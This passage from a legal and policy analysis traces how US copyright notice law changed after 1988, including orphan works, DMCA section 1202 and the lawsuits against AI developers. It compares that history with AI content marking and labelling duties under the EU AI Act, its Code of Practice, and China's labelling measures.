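Even a notice that owners could add late was incompatible with the Berne Convention, because under article 5(2) the "enjoyment and the exercise" of an author's rights "shall not be subject to any formality". Those rights also do not depend on whether the work is protected in its country of origin. Otherwise, the law of the country where the author claims protection determines the extent of protection and the remedies.

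A 1908 revision of the treaty banned formalities. The original 1886 text let countries insist on the formalities of the work's home country, and according to the Senate Judiciary Committee, some courts had used this to demand parallel formalities of their own. An American owner who failed to repair a missing notice still lost the copyright, so the committee concluded that the US could not join while it applied that rule to foreign works. The House Judiciary Committee's *Berne Convention Implementation Act of 1988* (1988) reports unanimous agreement that the notice requirement had to end, though the two committees disagreed about what else article 5(2) ruled out.

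The *Berne Convention Implementation Act of 1988* (1988) replaced "shall be placed on all" in section 401 with "may be placed on", effective 1 March 1989. Sections 405 and 406 continued to govern copies distributed before that date. Someone who published a book without notice on 28 February therefore had five years to register it, while someone who published the next day did not have to do anything. The Act did not restore copyright in works already in the public domain.

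Congress went further than the treaty required by making notice optional for American works too. Article 5(2) left it free to impose formalities on those works, and it did so with registration, keeping the rule that their owners must register before suing but exempting works from other Berne countries. It could have split the notice requirement in the same way. One good reason not to is that readers would then have had to find out where a book was first published before they could tell what a missing notice meant.

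### What a voluntary notice earns

Congress still wanted owners to use notices, so it added a reward in section 401(d). If published copies carry a proper notice and the copier had access to them, the court must give no weight to the copier's claim of innocent infringement when he asks for lower damages. Innocent copiers were already liable, and their innocence could only reduce the damages.

The reward for printing a notice is easiest to see in statutory damages. The 1988 Act doubled the usual range to between $500 and $20,000 and let courts go down to $200 for an innocent infringer. A notice rules out that reduction, which raises the lowest possible award by only $300. The larger gain is within the usual range, where the House Judiciary Committee found that judges had been treating the copier's innocence as a major factor in choosing the amount. But only owners who register in time can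 get statutory damages. For an owner who prints a notice and does nothing else, the reward applies only to actual damages, which the owner has to prove.

Certain employees of libraries, archives, non-profit schools and public broadcasters who prove that they infringed innocently owe no statutory damages, even when the copy had a notice. When a work consists mostly of US government material, which has no copyright, the owner gets the reward only if the notice identifies which parts are protected and which are not. This partly fixes the problem of vague notices under the 1909 Act.

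The new rules were harder on people who relied on a missing notice. Section 405 protects them only if the owner distributed the copies before 1 March 1989. A copier misled by a 1988 book without a notice could avoid all damages for copying he did before he learned of the registration. If the book came out in 1990, he could ask the court to reduce the damages, but he had no right to avoid them.

### Foreign works get their copyrights back

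In 1988 the House Judiciary Committee put off deciding whether the treaty obliged the US to restore copyright in foreign works that had lost it for lack of a notice. The committee thought businesses needed to be able to rely on the public domain, and it wanted time to consider the constitutional questions. The Uruguay Round Agreements Act of 1994, which put a set of world trade agreements into American law, restored copyright in many of these works on 1 January 1996, provided they were still in copyright in their home countries.

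The restoration was automatic, according to the U.S. Copyright Office. But many people had been using the works believing them to be free to use, and the Act gave these "reliance parties" some protection. For works from most countries, reliance parties were people already using a work before 8 December 1994. An owner had to notify them before enforcing a restored copyright against them.

American works could not regain their copyright, so *Night of the Living Dead* stayed in the public domain. A Japanese film that had also lost its American copyright for lack of a notice could regain it. Someone who examined an unmarked print of that Japanese film in 1990 could have correctly concluded that it was free to copy in the US. By 1996 that conclusion was wrong, although the print had not changed.

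### Why Congress made the notice optional

Congress wanted to join the Berne Convention mainly for trade reasons. The Senate Judiciary Committee noted that copyrighted works had earned the US a trade surplus of more than $1.5 billion in 1987, and that piracy abroad was reducing it. Joining would protect American authors in 24 more countries. It would also remove an embarrassment, because Thai officials kept asking why the US wanted them to fight piracy when it had not joined the treaty itself. Some American publishers already got Berne protection by publishing in Canada at the same time as in the US, but this was expensive and did not always work.

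The committee also cited an official estimate that American companies lost between $43 billion and $61 billion in 1986 because of weak intellectual property protection abroad. The estimate includes patents and trademarks, so we can infer little from it about copyright alone.

None of these reasons concerns whether people read notices or learned anything from them. The House Judiciary Committee did discuss that, and wrote favourably that many users, especially non-commercial ones, had come to rely on the notice as a convenient way to tell protected works from unprotected ones. The committee thought the US had stayed out of Berne because Congress did not want the kind of copyright law the treaty required. It described its bill as an attempt to comply with the treaty and "not necessarily to seek an ideal solution".

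The hearings followed the same priorities. The House subcommittee held six days of hearings and spent two entirely on moral rights, such as a director's right to object when a studio alters a film. On one other day, the main topics were jukeboxes, architecture, and formalities, including notice.

The 1989 change is therefore a weak precedent for making AI labels optional. Congress gave up a compulsory mark it considered useful in order to join a treaty, and that treaty does not stop a country from fining companies that omit AI labels. Anyone arguing for voluntary AI labels needs other evidence, such as evidence that people ignore the labels or that they cost too much. The committee's praise is not strong evidence for compulsory marks either, because the committee did not measure how much people relied on notices, and Blaisdell's survey was almost thirty years old by then.

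The 1976 Act is a better guide, because Congress was then deciding what the consequences of a missing notice should be. The Act still required a notice, but it gave owners time to correct an omission and protected people misled by the omission from having to pay damages.

The House Judiciary Committee did not expect the notice to disappear once it became voluntary. It wrote that "old habits die hard." The notice was also still useful under another copyright treaty, and it was probably the cheapest way for an owner to deter infringement.

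## Since 1989: optional notices, untraceable owners and a ban on removing marks

Someone who finds an American photograph first published in 1995 without a copyright notice can conclude almost nothing from the missing notice. The photographer has had copyright since taking the picture, and publishing it without a notice did not put that copyright at risk. The picture might still be free to use, for example because a federal employee took it as part of the job, but the user would have to learn that from another source.

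Litman writes that many Americans still think they need a notice and a registration to get a copyright. Her evidence is an anecdote. When she mentioned at a faculty lunch that protection was now automatic, her colleagues, all lawyers, were very surprised. A user who believes a notice is required may copy an unmarked picture in good faith, and the most he can then ask of a court is lower damages. A photographer who believes it may never object to copying that she could have stopped.

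A missing notice might still suggest that the owner doesn't mind copying. How strongly it suggests this depends on how many owners who do mind print a notice. The copyright system doesn't record that number, because owners can add a notice without telling any public office, so somebody would have to count notices on a sample of published copies. Even a careful owner might not bother to print one, because the legal benefit under section 401(d) is small. A picture on a website may also have had a notice that somebody cropped out.

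### Owners nobody can find

An orphan work is still in copyright, but people who want to use it cannot identify or find its owner. In *Economic Analysis of Copyright Notice*, the Berkeley law professor Peter Menell gives the example of a filmmaker who finds old photographs in an archive while researching a history of jazz. She may not be able to tell whether the photographs were ever copyrighted, whether the copyright has expired, or who owns it now. She can pay for a long investigation, leave the photographs out, or use them and risk large damages and a court order against the film if an owner appears.

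*Orphan Works and Mass Digitization* (2015) was the U.S. Copyright Office's second report on orphan works. It repeated the office's long-held view that too many valuable projects were not going ahead because users could neither find the owners of these works nor protect themselves from liability. The office recommended that Congress limit the liability of people who use orphan works in good faith. For some large digital collections, it proposed letting one organisation license a whole class of works for non-profit education and research, including works whose owners it had never contacted.

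The office gathered its evidence by consultation. Copyright Evidence's *United States Copyright Office (2015b)*, an entry in an online catalogue of copyright research, lists 180 written comments from 2012, and 166 more from 2014 along with 81 participants in public roundtables. People who have a problem are the most likely to respond to a consultation, so the responses are good evidence that the obstacle is real but weak evidence of how common it is.

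They also cannot show how much of the problem came from making the notice optional, because Congress changed several other rules between 1976 and 1998. Suppose a small publisher issued a book of photographs in 1950 with a proper notice. Under the original terms of the 1909 Act, its copyright would have ended in 1978, or in 2006 if the owner renewed it. A 1960 study for the Copyright Office found that owners were renewing only about 15% of registered copyrights. Most registered works therefore left copyright after 28 years, after which nobody needed to find their owners.

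Works created since 1978 need no renewal. Their copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years (plus 50 until 1998). If a photographer published a similar book in 1990 and died in 2010, the book will stay in copyright until the end of 2080, when the rights may belong to grandchildren who have never heard of it. Renewal had also updated the public record, because an owner who wanted the second term had to give the Copyright Office a name in the 28th year. Registration, which had created that record, also became voluntary, apart from the rule about registering before a lawsuit.

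Making the notice optional added to the problem of untraceable owners in two ways. A copy may now lack the name and date where a search would start, and a work now stays in copyright even if its owner omitted the notice. A church newsletter from 1960 usually entered the public domain on publication, while one from 1995 can become an orphan work, still in copyright but with an owner nobody can find.

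The second effect is probably larger, because a notice is often a poor guide to who owns an old work now. The 1950 book would have had a notice, but it would name a publisher that may have closed or sold the rights decades ago. Menell thinks a marking requirement would give his filmmaker "some valuable clues" but would not solve her problem. Litman adds that the law now lets owners split a copyright into any number of separately owned parts, and a one-line notice could hardly keep up with all of them.

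Litman criticizes Congress for dropping the notice requirement without providing another way to identify who claimed a work. American law had let copyrights change hands very freely, partly because a buyer or licensee could find that information in the notice. Copyrights still changed hands freely after 1989, but people could no longer rely on the notice. Her point is compatible with van Gompel's, that a notice goes out of date, if the notice mainly helped people who wanted to use fairly recent works.

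### Should formalities come back?

In *Reform(aliz)ing Copyright*, the legal scholar Christopher Sprigman (2004) argues that dropping formalities was harmful but drew little comment because the word "formalities" makes them sound trivial. The old system protected only rights that somebody had claimed, whereas everyone now gets full rights without claiming them. Sprigman thinks formalities had balanced rewards for authors against public access. His argument extends the filter account of the notice rule to registration and renewal.

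Sprigman wants new formalities that comply with the Berne Convention. Under one of his proposals, an owner who skipped the formality would keep the copyright, but anyone could use the work for a low fee fixed by law. This resembles Vestal's 1931 bill, and Solberg's objection to that bill applies here too. An owner who hasn't completed the formality can't refuse permission, and the power to refuse is a large part of the right.

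Ginsburg objects that such formalities penalise individual creators far more than companies. Suppose a photographer has 5,000 pictures and each takes two minutes to register. She would need about four working weeks, plus any fees, while a film studio with a few releases a year could leave the job to its legal department. Her argument fits the Senate committee's finding that commercial owners in the 1980s were registering nearly every significant work.

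Sprigman and Ginsburg disagree about what it means when someone skips a formality. The filter works well if most people who skip the step don't care about copyright, and badly if they lack time, money or legal advice. Ginsburg's objection is much stronger against registration than against notices, which software can add to thousands of pictures at once. But Stowe and Holmes lost their copyrights over notices, so people can still lose copyright over an easy formality if the penalty is severe and someone else does the printing.

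Menell would rather make owners easier to trace than punish them for leaving off a mark. He suggests content recognition software, which compares a file with a database of known works. YouTube's Content ID already does this with the videos people upload. Because the software matches the photograph itself, it can identify the work even if somebody has cropped out the name, and the database entry can change when the owner sells the rights.

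This would help a user only if the owner had put the work in the database. Doing so is itself a kind of registration, and Menell wants to reform the Berne Convention's limits on formalities. He also treats working out what the copyright covers as a separate problem from tracing the owner, and he doesn't expect technology alone to solve it. A disc jockey who mixes several dozen recordings might identify every composer and record label and still not know which samples need permission.

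AI companies could apply the same method by keeping digital fingerprints of everything their models produce. If a search found no match, the content could still have come from a company outside the scheme.

### The 1998 ban on removing marks

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 left the copyright notice optional but restricted what other people could do to it. Section 1202 protects copyright management information, which is optional data identifying a work, its author, its owner or its terms of use. The law firm ArentFox Schiff gives the title, author and terms of use as examples, and a copyright notice also counts.

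Skadden's *Digital Millennium Copyright Act Claims in AI-Training Cases* (2024) attributes the law partly to the slow internet connections of the late 1990s, when people often stripped copyright information from files to save bandwidth. Congress wanted to preserve this information because it showed who created and owned a work, and helped people track uses and arrange licences.

An owner who sues over removal has to prove two things about the defendant's state of mind:

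1. The defendant removed or altered the information intentionally, without permission from the owner or the law.
2. The defendant knew, or had reasonable grounds to know, that this would induce, enable, facilitate or conceal copyright infringement.

A magazine that has licensed a photograph and crops out the photographer's name to fit the page meets the first condition but probably not the second. A seller of pirated prints who crops out the name so that buyers can't trace the source meets both. The section also covers people who distribute works knowing that somebody has removed the information, if they also had reason to know that this would help or hide infringement.

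The test for false information is harder to meet, because the defendant must have known the information was false and intended to help or hide infringement. A publisher who prints © on an unaltered Shakespeare play would normally fall outside the section, because the play has no copyright to infringe. Section 1202 therefore does little about the unfounded copyright claims that were common under the 1909 Act.

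The owner can choose statutory damages of $2,500 to $25,000 for each violation. The lowest award is more than three times the $750 minimum for ordinary infringement. Courts have generally not required the owner to register the work first, so an owner who has never registered can gain more from a notice that someone removes than from one that stays in place.

The state of mind is often the hardest part to prove. The Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *McGucken v. Shutterstock, Inc* summarises a case in which a photographer sued an image platform that had removed his pictures after his lawyer complained. The appeals court agreed that his claims about copyright management information failed because he had no evidence that the platform had the necessary knowledge or intent. Website software and screenshots can also separate a picture from its data without anyone meaning to help infringement,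 and Section 1202 does not cover that kind of loss.

### The suits against AI developers

Copyright owners have sued AI companies under section 1202 on two theories. Under the "input" theory, a developer breaks the law by removing names and notices from works while preparing them as training data. Under the "output" theory, the developer breaks it when the finished model reproduces a work without its names and notices.

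The news sites Raw Story and AlterNet sued OpenAI on the input theory in February 2024. Together they owned more than 400,000 articles and columns, according to Skadden, and they alleged that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on thousands of them after removing the authors' names, titles and copyright information. If a court counted each article as one violation, damages for a thousand articles would be between $2.5 million and $25 million.

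Patently-O's *Raw Story v. OpenAI* (2024) explains that the publishers did not sue for ordinary infringement and could not examine the training data directly, because OpenAI had not published it. They relied on approximations of the data, where their articles seemed to appear without the copyright information. They also argued that ChatGPT would have included names and titles in its answers if it had been trained on intact articles. This second argument is weak evidence, since a model can be trained on bylines and still omit them from its answers.

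Judge Colleen McMahon dismissed the case in November 2024 because the publishers had not shown a concrete injury, which the US Constitution requires to sue in federal court. She later refused to let them amend their complaint. The case then moved to Judge Sidney Stein, who left her dismissal in place, as the law blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World recounts.

On 4 December 2026 the federal appeals court in New York revived the case by ordering the trial court to accept an amended complaint, according to Raw Story (2026). It did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law. Hamza Faisal (2026) reports in *US Appeals Court Revives Raw Story's Copyright Case Against OpenAI* that the judges split two to one. Judge Richard Wesley wrote for the majority that removing the information had allegedly involved making unauthorised copies of the articles, and that this was enough of an injury. Judge Dennis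 Jacobs dissented, arguing that the publishers would have suffered the same harm if OpenAI had left the information in place.

Jacobs's objection is serious because the majority recognised the copying as the injury and left "for another day" whether losing the mark is an injury in itself. If it isn't, section 1202 protects the mark only where the owner can show some other harm.

The Intercept, another news site, had more success in the trial court. It alleged that ChatGPT had reproduced some of its stories word for word without the author, title or copyright information, and offered this as evidence that OpenAI had removed the information during training. Judge Jed Rakoff let the removal claim against OpenAI proceed and dismissed the claims against Microsoft, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Intercept Media, Inc. v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025). He disagreed with McMahon, a judge on the same court, and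 compared the injury to the kind that courts had long recognised in copyright suits.

In April 2025 the federal trial court for the Southern District of New York (2025) allowed similar removal claims by the Daily News newspapers and the Center for Investigative Reporting to proceed, but held that The New York Times had failed to state one. The Intercept's suit is now part of the same group of cases before Judge Stein. OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), filed on 4 September 2026, covers that suit among others and asks Stein to rule for the company without a trial. In early November, Luis Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the publishers were still waiting for a ruling. Stein's timetable allowed further arguments on some claims until 18 December.

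The output theory has done worse. In *Doe v. GitHub*, anonymous programmers sued OpenAI, Microsoft and GitHub, Microsoft's code-sharing site. The programmers had published code under licences that let others reuse it if they kept the author's name and copyright notice. The companies trained the coding assistants Copilot and Codex on code from the site, and the programmers alleged that the assistants sometimes reproduced their work almost verbatim without the names and notices.

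The federal appeals court in San Francisco rejected the claim on 16 September 2026. Judge Eric Miller (2026), in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, accepted that the programmers could sue, because they faced a substantial risk of injury. But he held that the assistants did not "remove or alter" anything, because they created new works that had never contained the information, even if the code closely matched the original. The court did not consider the input theory because the programmers had forfeited it.

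In *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, Joe Mullin (2026) welcomed the decision on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had filed a brief arguing for this result. He called section 1202 a narrow provision that the programmers had tried to stretch into a new source of liability. The court's reading fits the ordinary meaning of "remove", but it means authors have no claim under this section when a model reproduces their work without their name. They could still sue for infringement if the output copied enough protected code, and the programmers' complaint also included two claims for breach of contract.

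The New York court does not have to follow the San Francisco one, but verbatim output may be too rare to support many claims. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reports that OpenAI counted 24 verbatim reproductions in 20 million chat logs, or about one in 830,000. That is the defendant's own count, and the publishers emphasise the 10.8 million articles they say the companies took. As of early December 2026, the input theory was still being litigated in New York, but none of these suits had established that an AI developer violated section 1202.

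### An optional mark that nobody may remove

Lawmakers could treat AI labels the same way, letting companies decide whether to add them and penalising people who remove them. Some AI labelling laws, including China's and California's, already restrict removal. On its own, a ban on removal can only preserve labels that somebody chose to add.

Suppose companies label half of all AI-made items, and 60% of those labels survive copying and reposting. Readers then see labels on 30% of AI-made items. If everyone obeyed a ban on removing labels and no labels got lost by accident, that figure would rise to 50%. If AI makes 30% of all items, as in the earlier example, the chance that an unlabelled item is AI-made would fall from 23% to about 18%. Lowering it further would require more companies to label their items.

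A removal ban for AI labels would also need someone to enforce it. A photographer whose name is removed from a picture may lose credit and income, so she has a reason to sue. An AI company whose label is removed from a fake video may lose nothing, and may even be glad that nobody can trace the video to its product. The harm falls on viewers or the person in the video, who didn't attach the label. A regulator could enforce the ban for them without having to prove personal injury, which Raw Story struggled to do.

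The second state-of-mind test would have to change too, because removing an AI label doesn't necessarily help anyone infringe copyright. Lawmakers could instead ask whether the person knew that the removal was likely to deceive viewers. They would also have to decide what counts as removal. For example, someone could give a labelled picture to an image generator that adds no labels and ask for a close copy. Under Miller's reading of section 1202, this would not be removal, because the new picture never had a label.

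## The European Union: fines for missing marks and labels

The European Union requires AI marks and fines companies that leave them out. Article 50 of the AI Act imposes four duties. Two concern AI systems that people encounter directly, such as chatbots and cameras meant to detect emotions. The other two concern content. A company that supplies an image generator must put a machine-readable mark in its output, and a business that publishes a deepfake must add a label that people can see or hear.

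Suppose an advertising agency uses OpenAI's image generator to make a realistic picture of a famous footballer holding a drink. OpenAI must mark the picture so that software can recognise it as AI-made. The agency must also label the picture as AI-made for the public, and can't rely on OpenAI's mark because viewers wouldn't see it.

The current wording is in the European Commission's *Article 50*. The Commission, the EU's executive, explained how it reads that wording in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

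### Providers, deployers and everyone else

OpenAI is a provider in this example. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it in the EU under its own name, even free of charge. The agency is a deployer, a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. A company can be both. The drinks company is neither if it commissioned the advertisement and left the agency to decide whether and how to use AI.

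Companies outside the EU have the same duties if people in the EU use the output. The European Commission counts posting a deepfake on the open internet as directing it at the EU, so the duties apply broadly to foreign deployers. The law firm Reed Smith thinks a foreign company may have to block European visitors to avoid the labelling rule.

People who use AI in a personal capacity have no duty to label what they make. This covers someone who makes a deepfake for fun and posts it on social media, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. If they regularly earn money from such posts, the activity is professional and each deepfake needs a label. A viewer of an unlabelled clip usually can't tell whether the person who posted it was acting personally or professionally.

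Article 50 also places no duty on a platform that only hosts what others have made. The European Commission "strongly" encourages platforms to keep the marks and labels on uploaded content. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to reduce serious risks such as disinformation. It lists prominent labels on deceptive images as one way to do so, whether or not AI made the images.

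### The provider's mark

Providers must both mark their output and make it detectable, so a watermark that nobody has the software to read would not comply. The marking and detection methods must be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable (able to work with other companies' systems) as far as is technically feasible. Providers can also take cost and the current state of the technology into account.

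A missing mark is therefore weak evidence that the provider broke the law. If someone edits a picture so heavily that the watermark disappears, the provider may still have used the best method available. An authority would mainly have to judge the marking system and could not infer a breach from one unmarked picture. American courts applying the old notice rule looked instead at the copies themselves.

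Article 50 requires the information to reach people by the time they first see the content. For machine-readable marks, the European Commission takes this to mean the moment when a person opens the detection tool to check. That is probably the only workable reading, because people can't see the marks themselves.

Providers don't have to mark content when AI does standard editing or leaves the substance of the original intact. The Commission's examples include correcting grammar, removing red-eye and adding colour to a black-and-white photograph. But summarising an article requires a mark, and so does removing a person from a photograph if that changes its meaning. The Commission also excludes computer code, AI translations and very short texts such as image captions from the duty.

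Unlike a copyright notice, which names the owner, the European mark has to show how the content came about. The Commission says that when marking content, providers should not process information about who created it. An investigator may therefore learn from the mark that AI made a deepfake but get no clue to the person responsible.

### The deployer's label

Under the AI Act, a deepfake is content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and falsely appears authentic or truthful. The European Commission reads "existing" to include things that could plausibly exist. A photorealistic portrait of an invented person can therefore be a deepfake, as Reed Smith points out. So can an AI image that makes a product look better than it is. Content can be a deepfake even if the deployer did not mean to deceive anyone.

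Deployers must also label AI-written or AI-altered text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The European Commission understands this to cover politics, health, the environment, consumer safety and many other subjects. Its examples include an AI summary of a newspaper article about a town council and a weather service's AI-written storm warning.

A lot of AI content still needs no label. The table gives examples from the guidelines, most of which need a machine-readable mark anyway.

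| AI content | Why it needs no label | Must the provider mark it? |
|---|---|---|
| A picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower | Nobody would take it for real | Yes |
| A fantasy novel | It does not inform the public on a matter of public interest | Yes |
| A deepfake that a private person posts on social media | The use is personal | Yes |
| A newspaper article that an editor has checked | The newspaper takes responsibility for it | Yes |
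| A photograph with red-eye removed | The change is too small | No |

Police can also use unlabelled deepfakes where the law authorises them to do so in order to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crime.

### Text that an editor has checked

The exception for newspaper articles has two conditions. A person must have reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it, and a person or organisation must hold editorial responsibility for publishing it. The European Commission expects the reviewer to know the subject and, at a minimum, to check the facts. A spell-check or a quick approval doesn't count. If AI makes a substantive change after the editor signs off, the exception no longer applies.

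Because of this exception, a missing label may give a reader no information about whether AI wrote an article. Suppose a newspaper publishes 1,000 articles a month, AI drafts 400 of them, and editors check every one properly. The newspaper can comply fully without labelling any of them. If it labels none, the chance that an unlabelled article came from AI is 40%, the same as before the reader looked for a label.

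The missing label does imply that somebody has checked the article and will answer for it. The Commission says that publishers relying on the exception should make the name and contact details of whoever is responsible easy to find, for example in a printed book's edition notice. A publisher who leaves off the AI label is therefore expected to supply a name, much as publishers did in the old copyright notice.

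This may be a good trade-off for news, since a fact-checked AI draft is probably more reliable than an unchecked human one. But readers have to trust that the review took place. A website that publishes unchecked AI articles without labels is breaking the law, but its pages may look just like those of a careful newspaper.

### Art, satire and fiction

Deployers must still disclose deepfakes in works that are evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional, but they can do so without spoiling the work. If a film includes a digitally de-aged actor, the deployer could presumably disclose this in an opening title instead of showing an icon beside his face throughout the film.

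The European Commission interprets this lighter rule strictly. The audience must be able to see that the work is art or satire, and the ordinary labelling rule applies to work that both informs and entertains. Advertisements will rarely qualify for the lighter rule. The agency's picture of the footballer would need the ordinary label, even if the agency considered it creative.

The rule spares filmmakers the problem that American wallpaper designers had with the copyright notice, but a discreetly placed label is easier to lose. Someone who posts a 20-second scene from the film may leave out the opening title, and Article 50 does not require private users to add a new label. We should therefore expect unlabelled clips from films that disclosed their deepfakes properly.

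### When the duties began

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. An amendment adopted shortly beforehand gave providers until 2 December 2026 to meet the marking and detection duty for generative AI systems that were already on the market. Providers of new systems had to comply from August, and deployers had no extra time to start labelling.

Pictures, audio and video don't need a label if AI generated them before the rules took effect, Reed Smith explains. A deepfake that a company made on 1 August 2026 and publishes in 2030 needs no label. For text on matters of public interest, the rule depends on the date of publication, so an article that AI wrote in July needed a label if it was published in September without an editor's review.

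Dates also mattered when the US changed its rules for copyright notices, but a notice normally included the year. An unmarked picture may have no date, and the metadata that could have shown when AI generated it is often missing too. Even a regulator may therefore struggle to tell whether an unlabelled deepfake was subject to the duty.

### The Code of Practice

Companies have to work out which methods are good enough to comply with Article 50. They can choose to follow the Code of Practice of 10 June 2026, which covers this in detail. According to the European Commission, six independent experts led the drafting, with more than 187 participants from industry, universities, civil society and elsewhere. The Code has one section for providers and another for deployers.

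Providers who sign the code agree to use at least two layers of marking in most cases because, according to Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice*, no single technique currently meets all four of the Act's requirements. The usual combination is digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark, as the Portuguese law firm PLMJ explains in its *Code of Conduct on the transparency of AI-generated content* (2026). Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only one kind of mark.

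Providers also have to offer a detection tool, normally for free. PLMJ reports that only specialists will have access to less reliable methods, including the detection of watermarks in plain text. This restriction is understandable, because *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* found that such detectors often flag human writing. But it may leave ordinary readers with no way to check a suspicious paragraph, which is hard to reconcile with the Commission's view that detection must be available to the people exposed to the content.

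For images, a negative result from a tool like Google's should become more informative in 2027, because under the Code, watermark detection is supposed to work across companies by 2 February. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) mentions partnerships with OpenAI, Nvidia and Apple, among others. If one search covered every major generator, finding no watermark would be much stronger evidence that an image was not AI-generated, although the search would still miss images from companies outside the scheme and images whose marks somebody had removed.

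Article 50 does not forbid users to remove a mark. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the Code requires providers to ban removal and tampering in their terms of use, but doesn't make them responsible for what users then do. These terms bind the provider's customers, but are much less useful against a stranger who later downloads a picture and strips the metadata.

Slaughter and May also ask who would be liable if someone removed a robust mark from a deepfake and then spread the deepfake widely. The provider could say that it had done everything feasible, and the platform could say that it was only a host. The Code does not settle this, and if the person who removed the mark was acting in a private capacity, there may be nobody to fine under Article 50.

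Deployers who sign the Code agree to use the EU's icon or an equivalent label. According to the website PayTechLaw, the icon has three versions: a basic one, one for fully AI-generated content, and one for human work that AI has partly changed. The Commission tested the icons on users, who recognised the basic one more easily when text accompanied it, according to CADE's *EU publishes icons for labelling AI-generated content*. *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Munch, 2026) adds that the Code encourages providers to build in an option for applying a visible label. With that option, the agency could label its footballer in the program it used to make him.

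Deployers also agree to let people report labelling errors and to correct them quickly. This resembles the repair rule in the 1976 US Copyright Act, but correcting a label under the Code doesn't cancel the breach. At most, it could help persuade an authority to impose a smaller fine.

### Who signed, and what signing is worth

According to the European Commission, 266 organisations had signed by 18 November 2026. Of these, 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers, so 56 had signed both. The providers include the French company Mistral and the large American companies that had joined by August. Midjourney and xAI, two well-known makers of image generators, were not on the list. The deployers include Lufthansa, Getty Images, several Lithuanian and Greek news sites, and the National Bank of Romania.

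The number of signatures is a poor measure of how much content is marked, because many signatories are small firms. Signing also doesn't mean that a company agrees with the whole policy. Meta signed but warned that a growing variety of labels could end up "overwhelming people", PPC Land reports.

In July 2026 the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, found the Code adequate. A company that signs can therefore use the Code to show that it complies with Article 50, and authorities will focus on whether it keeps its commitments. They may also reduce a fine because the company followed the Code. But signing is not conclusive proof of compliance, as Reed Smith notes, and authorities can still investigate.

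A company that doesn't sign the Code has broken no rule. It has to show by other means that its marks or labels are good enough, which may involve comparing its methods with the Code's point by point, according to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content*. It can also expect more requests for information. The closest American parallel to signing is the voluntary copyright notice after 1989, which gave owners a modest advantage in court. Signing is probably worth more to a large company, because its advantage applies to every inspection and the possible fines are far higher.

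### What a missing mark or label costs

The maximum fine for breaching Article 50 is €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous year, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is the lower of the two. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €300 million, while the limit for a start-up with a turnover of €2 million would be €60,000. EU institutions can be fined up to €750,000.

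These fines are maximums. The European Commission says that authorities should consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, whether it was deliberate and how far the company cooperated. A publisher that forgot one label and added it the next morning should be treated very differently from one that never labelled anything. The 1909 US Copyright Act left courts little room to make that distinction when a whole edition lacked its notice.

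National market surveillance authorities, which also police product safety, do most of the enforcement. The Commission's AI Office handles systems that a company built on its own general-purpose model, and those integrated into the largest platforms and search engines. In the footballer example, the AI Office would deal with OpenAI's missing mark, and a national authority would deal with the agency's missing label. The European Data Protection Supervisor covers the EU's own institutions.

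Anyone with grounds to think a company has broken the rules can complain to an authority, even if they are not personally affected. But a complaint is only a request for the authority to act, and Article 50 offers no reward for making one, unlike the American law of 1802 on false notices.

It is too soon to judge how strictly the authorities will enforce these duties. By 5 December 2026 the labelling duty had applied for four months, and the marking duty had applied to older AI systems for three days. The size of the maximum fine is a poor guide to enforcement, just as the 1909 Act's fine for fraudulent notices was a poor guide to how often anyone would be prosecuted.

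Under Article 50, a missing label does not change anyone's private rights. The European Commission says that a label has no effect on whether a deepfake qualifies for copyright, and the Act does not remove copyright from a work because its label is missing. A label also does not make unlawful content lawful. If the agency used the footballer's face without permission, he may be able to sue under national laws that protect a person's image, even if the agency labelled the picture correctly. If the label is missing, the agency may also have to pay a fine, but Article 50 gives the footballer no damages for the omission.

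## China and India: platforms must act when a mark is missing

Unlike Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, the Chinese and Indian rules impose duties on platforms that only host other people's content. If a user uploads AI-made content without a mark, the platform must look for other evidence of AI and add a label if it finds enough.

The Chinese rules took effect on 1 September 2025. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, and three other agencies issued them in the *Notice on Issuing the Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content* (2025). AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, has an English translation, *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025).

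### China's visible and hidden labels

The Measures cover text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes. They require "explicit" labels, which people can clearly see or hear, and "implicit" labels, which are in the file's data and hard to notice.

Companies that supply AI tools must add an explicit label when the service could confuse or mislead the public. The CAC's 2022 rules on "deep synthesis" list these services, which include face swapping and voice imitation. A video needs a conspicuous label on its opening screen and around the player. The company may also label the middle and end, which would help when someone cuts a clip from the video. If users can download the content, the file must contain the explicit label. The Standardization Administration of China's compulsory national standard, *Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025), gives the technical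 details and sample labels.

The implicit label goes in the file's metadata. It records that the content is AI-generated, the name or code of the company that supplied the tool, and a reference number for the item. The Measures encourage watermarks but do not require them. A screenshot can therefore destroy China's compulsory hidden mark, so platforms will often receive AI content without it.

### How a Chinese platform must treat unmarked content

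Article 6 of the Measures sets out what a platform must do when someone publishes content on it:

| What the platform finds | What it must tell viewers |
|---|---|
| Metadata showing that the content is AI-generated | It is AI-generated |
| No such metadata, but the user declares that it is AI-generated | It might be AI-generated |
| Neither, but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of AI | It is suspected of being AI-generated |
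| None of these | Nothing |

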